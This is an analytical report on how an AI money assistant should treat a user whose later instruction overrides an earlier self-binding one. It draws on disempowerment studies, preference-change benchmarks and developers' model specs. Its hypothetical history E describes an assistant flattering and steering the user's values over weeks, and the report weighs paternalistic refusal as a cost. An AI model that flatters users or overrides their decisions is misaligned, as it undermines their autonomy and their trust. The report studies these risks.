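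The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development. Where value judgements were at stake, users most often asked for a verdict on someone in their lives or on their own conduct, with questions like "am I wrong", and they seldom disputed the answer.

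Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This offers little reassurance, because they generally counted a case only when the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had thoroughly changed would see no problem to report, so she would be missing from the count, and she would pass Kanwal and Tran's test of endorsement for the same reason. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, whereas the encouragement in history E was spread over weeks.

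The researchers studied how users felt about such exchanges in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret.

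People who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Some may also have good reasons for wanting a firm opinion. Still, a developer who trained an assistant on these ratings could end up rewarding the kind of reply that Ana received in history E. She might have sincerely given a thumbs up to every message that praised her idea. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test the sort of model that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Selecting the replies it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

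## Which criteria an AI assistant can check

Ana's June message reads the same in all five histories, so an assistant could not distinguish them using only the message. But it also knows when she wrote and how often she has asked, and it has any reasons she gives, her earlier conversations if it has kept them, and the movements in the accounts it manages. It can look up public facts, such as whether the regulator has issued a warning about her savings company. It can also reread every reply it has sent her, which gives it a more complete record of its own influence on her than most friends would have of theirs.

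The assistant can't see most of Ana's life. It can't tell whether someone is standing behind her as she types, or whether the person typing is Ana. It knows how she slept or whom she saw at the weekend only if she mentions it. Nobody, including Ana, knows whether she will approve of the decision in five years.

The table matches each test with the closest thing an assistant could observe. The tests come from the philosophers, but the signs and questions are this report's own untested suggestions.

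| Test | Fact it needs | Nearest observable sign | How the sign misleads | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What Ana learned, and what she would have wanted in January on that supposition | She cites news that the assistant can look up | The news may be true and still not be why she changed | "If the warning turned out to be wrong, would you start saving again?" |
| Truth about value | Whether time with a child really matters more than a house | None, beyond whether her reasons fit together | A bad value can come with consistent reasons | "What do you now think was wrong with the old plan?" |
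| Aspiration | Whether she was working to acquire the new value | Old messages about wanting a child | People prepare for many things without telling an assistant | "Did you expect your plans to change like this?" |
| Endorsement | Whether she stands by the wish on reflection | She says so | She may be making up a reason, or borrowing one from the question | "Here is what you wrote in January. How does it look to you now?" |
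| History | Who or what changed her, and by what means | New names in her messages, fewer old ones | A new baby can have the same effect as a controlling group | "Whom have you talked to about this, and did anyone disagree?" |
| The assistant's own influence | What she would want if it had said nothing | Its past replies | They show what it said, but not what difference it made | "Would you like to see what I've told you about this?" |
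| Persistence | Whether the wish will outlast her mood | She asks again on another day | Pressure and habit last too | "May I check with you tomorrow morning?" |
| Authority of the earlier self | What she wanted the refusal to guard against | The wording of the January request | She may not have imagined the case that arose | "When you asked me to refuse, what were you worried about?" |

The test of information is the easiest to run, because the assistant can check the regulator's website before it asks Ana anything. The next easiest is to check its own influence. If the assistant finds that it sent forty messages praising spending, it has good reason to suspect that it swayed her, though Ana might have wanted the money anyway. Tests of history matter most in history C, but that is also where the assistant has the least evidence. Weeks without a mention of her friends would be a good sign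 of isolation, but we would expect the same from a woman with a newborn.

### How well current systems notice a change

To use these signs, an assistant has to connect remarks made months apart, such as a mention of a midwife in March and a question about savings in June. Li and colleagues, who also surveyed people about their changing preferences, tested this ability in AI models with a benchmark called HorizonBench. In it, a simulated user talks to an assistant for six months and mentions a life event without saying what it changed. For example, someone who used to enjoy open-ended philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The model reads the whole history, which is roughly as long as a 400-page book, and picks from five replies the one that suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

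The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. The models averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so much of the difficulty seems to come from using a long history at all, and only a little from updating an old preference. The change was usually clear to people. Given the old preference and what the user said about the life event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases.

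On a separate set of 200 questions, two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored 63.5% and 28.5%. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, scoring 58% and 27%. But when Li and colleagues added one sentence to those conversations, with the user stating the change, the scores rose by 11 and 22 points. This is a good reason to ask Ana what has changed instead of trying to infer it. Searching her old messages would be a poor substitute. People rarely mention a preference when they describe the event that changed it, so a search for "house" would miss a message about the midwife. For this reason, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, slightly less than random selection would have.

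### What counts as the right answer

In HorizonBench, the new preference is always the correct one. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, take the same approach in one of their five tasks, and count it as an error if a model follows a preference that the user has since replaced. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, turn this into a formula:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

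P is the share of relevant current facts that a reply includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. A reply that includes all three current facts but also relies on the one outdated fact scores 1 − 1/4 × 1, or 0.75. Penalizing the use of outdated facts makes sense when someone has grown bored of a film director. But in history C, an assistant would lose marks for mentioning the January plan, even though that might be the most useful thing it could do.

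*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite presumption and treats an isolated contradiction as noise. It builds profiles of 200 users from more than a million records of social media activity. Explicit evidence of a preference, such as a like or a supportive comment, counts for one point, and implicit evidence, such as lingering over a post, counts for half. A long-term preference needs 20 points to enter the profile if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest, such as an upcoming trip, needs only three. This tests for persistence, which suits a taste for cooking videos that someone might show hundreds of times. It doesn't suit a rare decision like giving up a house, so Ana's single message in June would look like noise.

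In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record where a preference applies. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. If a user orders oat milk for one delivery, the model limits the record to that delivery. If he asks the assistant to stop considering his taste for spicy food, the model keeps the record but marks it as retracted. The system did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. It could record Ana's house plan as superseded, with the June message as evidence. But it has no field for why she changed, so histories B and C could produce the same record.

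A preference can also remain valid but not fit the occasion. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the same preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market. He can afford it in the first situation, but in the second he has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right prepared reply in both situations, but when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told him to skip the urn and have coffee somewhere else later. Across eight models, both written replies were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs, and in most pairs the models applied the preference both times. The exact figures deserve some caution because another AI model did the scoring and replies that hedged between two options were left out. Still, an assistant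 with this fault might keep paying £300 a month into a failing company because Ana likes to save.

A false memory can also make an assistant less accurate. Xiang and colleagues put a user's mistaken recollection, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before factual questions. One model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. If Ana once said she was worried that her savings company was in trouble, an assistant might later treat her worry as evidence that it was.

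Li and colleagues record the life event behind every change, so their data could support a test of causes. But none of these six projects scores a model on judging whether the cause of a change was legitimate. If a simulated user in HorizonBench joined a cult, the benchmark would count the preferences he got from the cult as the right answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version ranked instructions by who gave them. According to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions took priority over implicit ones of the same rank, and then later instructions took priority over earlier ones. Ana gave both of her instructions explicitly, so the one from June takes priority over the one from January. Without an exception, this rule would make any self-binding instruction useless, because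 the message it is meant to guard against always comes later.

OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged, but the new version gives more guidance on reading a user's intentions. A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think. OpenAI's example is someone who might regret sending an angry email, which is close to history D. The model can mention the possible regret and help her reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

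That last rule greatly limits the use of idealized advisers. An assistant could imagine a fully informed Ana to help it think of questions worth asking, but it couldn't overrule the real Ana because the imagined one would disagree with her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The angry email is one such example, since almost everyone agrees that it can wait, but the case of a mother who no longer wants a house is harder.

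The new version also explains how past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that this context shouldn't override the details of a request. So the assistant can use the January plan to interpret the June message, but not to override it. These are OpenAI's aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

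Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to what users want right now, their deeper goals and their unstated standards. Claude should also respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

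In history A these aims agree, since Ana wants her money out and her deeper goal is to keep it. In history B, someone has to decide what her long-term flourishing consists of, and she would answer differently in January and June. The bug example suggests that Claude should voice any concern and then do as she asks. Askell and colleagues also insist that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, so the assistant has to weigh the downside of refusing Ana.

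### Follow, refuse, ask or wait

One way to count it is to compare two mistakes. Let p be the chance that Ana's new instruction is unsound, meaning that she has good grounds to disown it, perhaps because someone pressured her or because it rests on a false report. Let L be the loss if the assistant follows an unsound instruction, and C the cost if it refuses a sound one. On average, following loses pL and refusing loses (1 − p)C. Following is therefore better when pL is less than (1 − p)C, which works out as

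p < C / (C + L)

If wrongly emptying the fund would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, then C is 1, L is 9 and the threshold is 10%. For a dinner order, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold is about 50%.

The assistant usually has more than two options. Suppose p is 20%. The assistant could also ask Ana a question, with a loss of 0.1 in time and annoyance. Or it could stop the monthly payments today and release the fund after a week's notice, during which she can cancel.

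| Option | Loss if the request is sound | Loss if it is unsound | Average loss at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask, then pay or refuse | 0.15 | 2.8 | 0.68 |
| Stop payments, give a week's notice | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 |

The figures for asking assume that Ana would give a reassuring answer 95% of the time if her request is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. A reassuring answer lowers p from 20% to about 7%, so the assistant pays. A worrying answer raises p to about 78%, so the assistant refuses.

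A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the assistant does. Suppose the group has coached Ana so well that she would give a reassuring answer 80% of the time even if her request was unsound. A reassuring answer would then lower p only to about 17%, which is still over the threshold. The assistant would refuse whatever she said, so asking would bother her without affecting the decision.

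A week's notice is better than either paying or refusing outright when p is between about 4% and 41%. It works because Ana's message contains two requests that don't need the same answer. She can restart a monthly payment in a minute, but rebuilding the fund would take her months.

All these numbers are invented, and C and L are value judgements as much as estimates. Ana implied in January that losing the fund would be very bad, but in June she implies that it wouldn't be. An assistant that uses her January value for L has already partly sided with her January view. It could avoid some of this problem by asking her, when she first makes the request, exactly what the request should cover.

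The rule also treats taking a decision away from someone as an ordinary harm, which a large enough L can outweigh. Enoch's idea of sovereignty, that a person should have the last word over her own life, suggests that this is a mistake, as does OpenAI's guidance. When a capable adult is deciding about her own money, a high p is normally a reason to warn her and ask again. Refusing is an option here mainly because Ana requested it.

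### Questions that supply their own answers

Asking people questions can help them work out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through dialogue. In one study, 21 people judged whether a computer character was picking apples respectfully in a small world of orchards with different owners. In another, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when any choice could hurt someone. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then suggested features they might be relying on and others they might consider, and they explained why these did or didn't matter to them. In the full design, this exchange repeats until the person confirms that their view is stable, but in the studies it happened only once.

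Another model then used the conversation to predict each person's verdicts on 50 scenarios. It was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective questions. However, participants gave those verdicts after the dialogue, so some of the improvement may have come from people adopting the features the system had suggested, which would have made their verdicts easier to predict.

Ana's assistant would face the same problem. If it asks "Is it because of the cost of childcare?", it gives her a respectable reason that she may accept whether or not it was hers. The experiments on political attitudes suggest that arguing for that reason could then lead her to believe it. An assistant can reduce this risk by quoting the January message exactly and asking "What has changed?" before it suggests anything. It should also avoid a tone that pleads with her to keep saving ("Are you really going to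 give up on your dream?") or to spend the money ("Don't you deserve to enjoy your money?").

### Paternalism and privacy

Some people will object to the assistant asking any questions, because it is Ana's money and she didn't hire an assistant to examine her motives. This objection is strong if the assistant keeps asking until it gets the answer it prefers, since repeated questions can wear someone down as well as a refusal can. It is weaker if the assistant asks one question and then acts, especially for someone who asked to be protected from herself.

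A better complaint is that the assistant applies its checks in only one direction. It accepted Ana's January plan without asking who had suggested it or whether she had slept. If it questions her only when she stops saving, it is enforcing a view about thrift. A fair assistant would ask the same questions if she wrote at midnight to put her whole salary into the fund.

Privacy is harder to protect because the tests of history work best with the information people have most reason to keep private. Jiang and colleagues simulate users' activity across six services, including Instagram, a chatbot and a calendar, and about 95% of the underlying signals are implicit, such as scrolling past a post. An assistant with that much access might notice that dinners with friends disappeared from Ana's calendar in April. That would be its best evidence of the group's influence, unless the dinners stopped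 for another reason, such as a new baby. The same records would show what she responds to, which could make the assistant much better at the flattery in history E. Someone in the group who got hold of her phone could also ask the assistant what it knew.

Because these records would prove so little, it seems better for an assistant to use what Ana told it so that it could manage her money, and to ask her about the rest. It will then miss some cases of pressure that a more intrusive assistant would catch.

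### The rule in Ana's five histories

In history A, the costs are reversed. Leaving the money in a failing company could lose most of it, while moving it unnecessarily would cost Ana a little interest. If C is 20 and L is 1, the threshold is about 95%, so the assistant should get the money out unless it is nearly certain that doing so is a mistake. Once the money is safe, it can ask whether she wants to keep saving with another company. Looking up the warning takes seconds, and if there is none, the assistant should tell Ana before doing anything else.

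For the remaining cases, suppose again that C is 1 and L is 9. In history B, the assistant may know from earlier messages that Ana has had a child, and might put p at 10%. It shows her the January request and asks what has changed. She says she has thought about it for weeks and wants to rent near her sister. Her answer lowers p to about 3%, just low enough that paying at once is better than giving a week's notice. The assistant should pay, even if it would have bought the house in her place.

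If Ana never mentions the group, the assistant has no reason to set p higher in history C than in history B. It will probably pay, and a better formula wouldn't prevent this, because she hasn't given it the evidence it needs. Suppose instead she has written that the others think the fund is selfish and that she no longer sees her old friends. If p rises to 50%, holding the money is the best option, with an average loss of 0.5, compared with 0.65 for a week's notice and 4.5 for paying. More questions may not help if she has been coached, and a question about pressure could put her at risk if someone else reads it. The assistant could suggest that she talk to an independent adviser, and offer her a small sum straight away in case she needs the money to leave.

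On the angry evening in history D, p was 75% on the earlier invented figures, and the January request covers just this sort of night, so the assistant should wait. If Ana asks again in the morning, p falls to 25%, which is still too high for paying at once but well within the range where a week's notice is best. The assistant therefore stops the payments, starts the week's notice and tells her how to cancel. If wrongly paying were only twice as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold for paying at once would be 33%, and Ana would get the money by asking again in the morning.

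The calculation is least reliable in history E. The assistant that estimates p is the one that spent weeks praising the idea, and whatever led it to flatter her may also make her request look sound to it. It can still tell her what is in its records, stop praising the idea, and let her discuss the decision with a person or with a separate system that has not seen the conversations. It shouldn't start praising the house to compensate, because that would be a second attempt to steer her. If she still wants the money after a few weeks without encouragement, the assistant should pay, because withholding the money any longer would give the system that influenced her even more control over her life.
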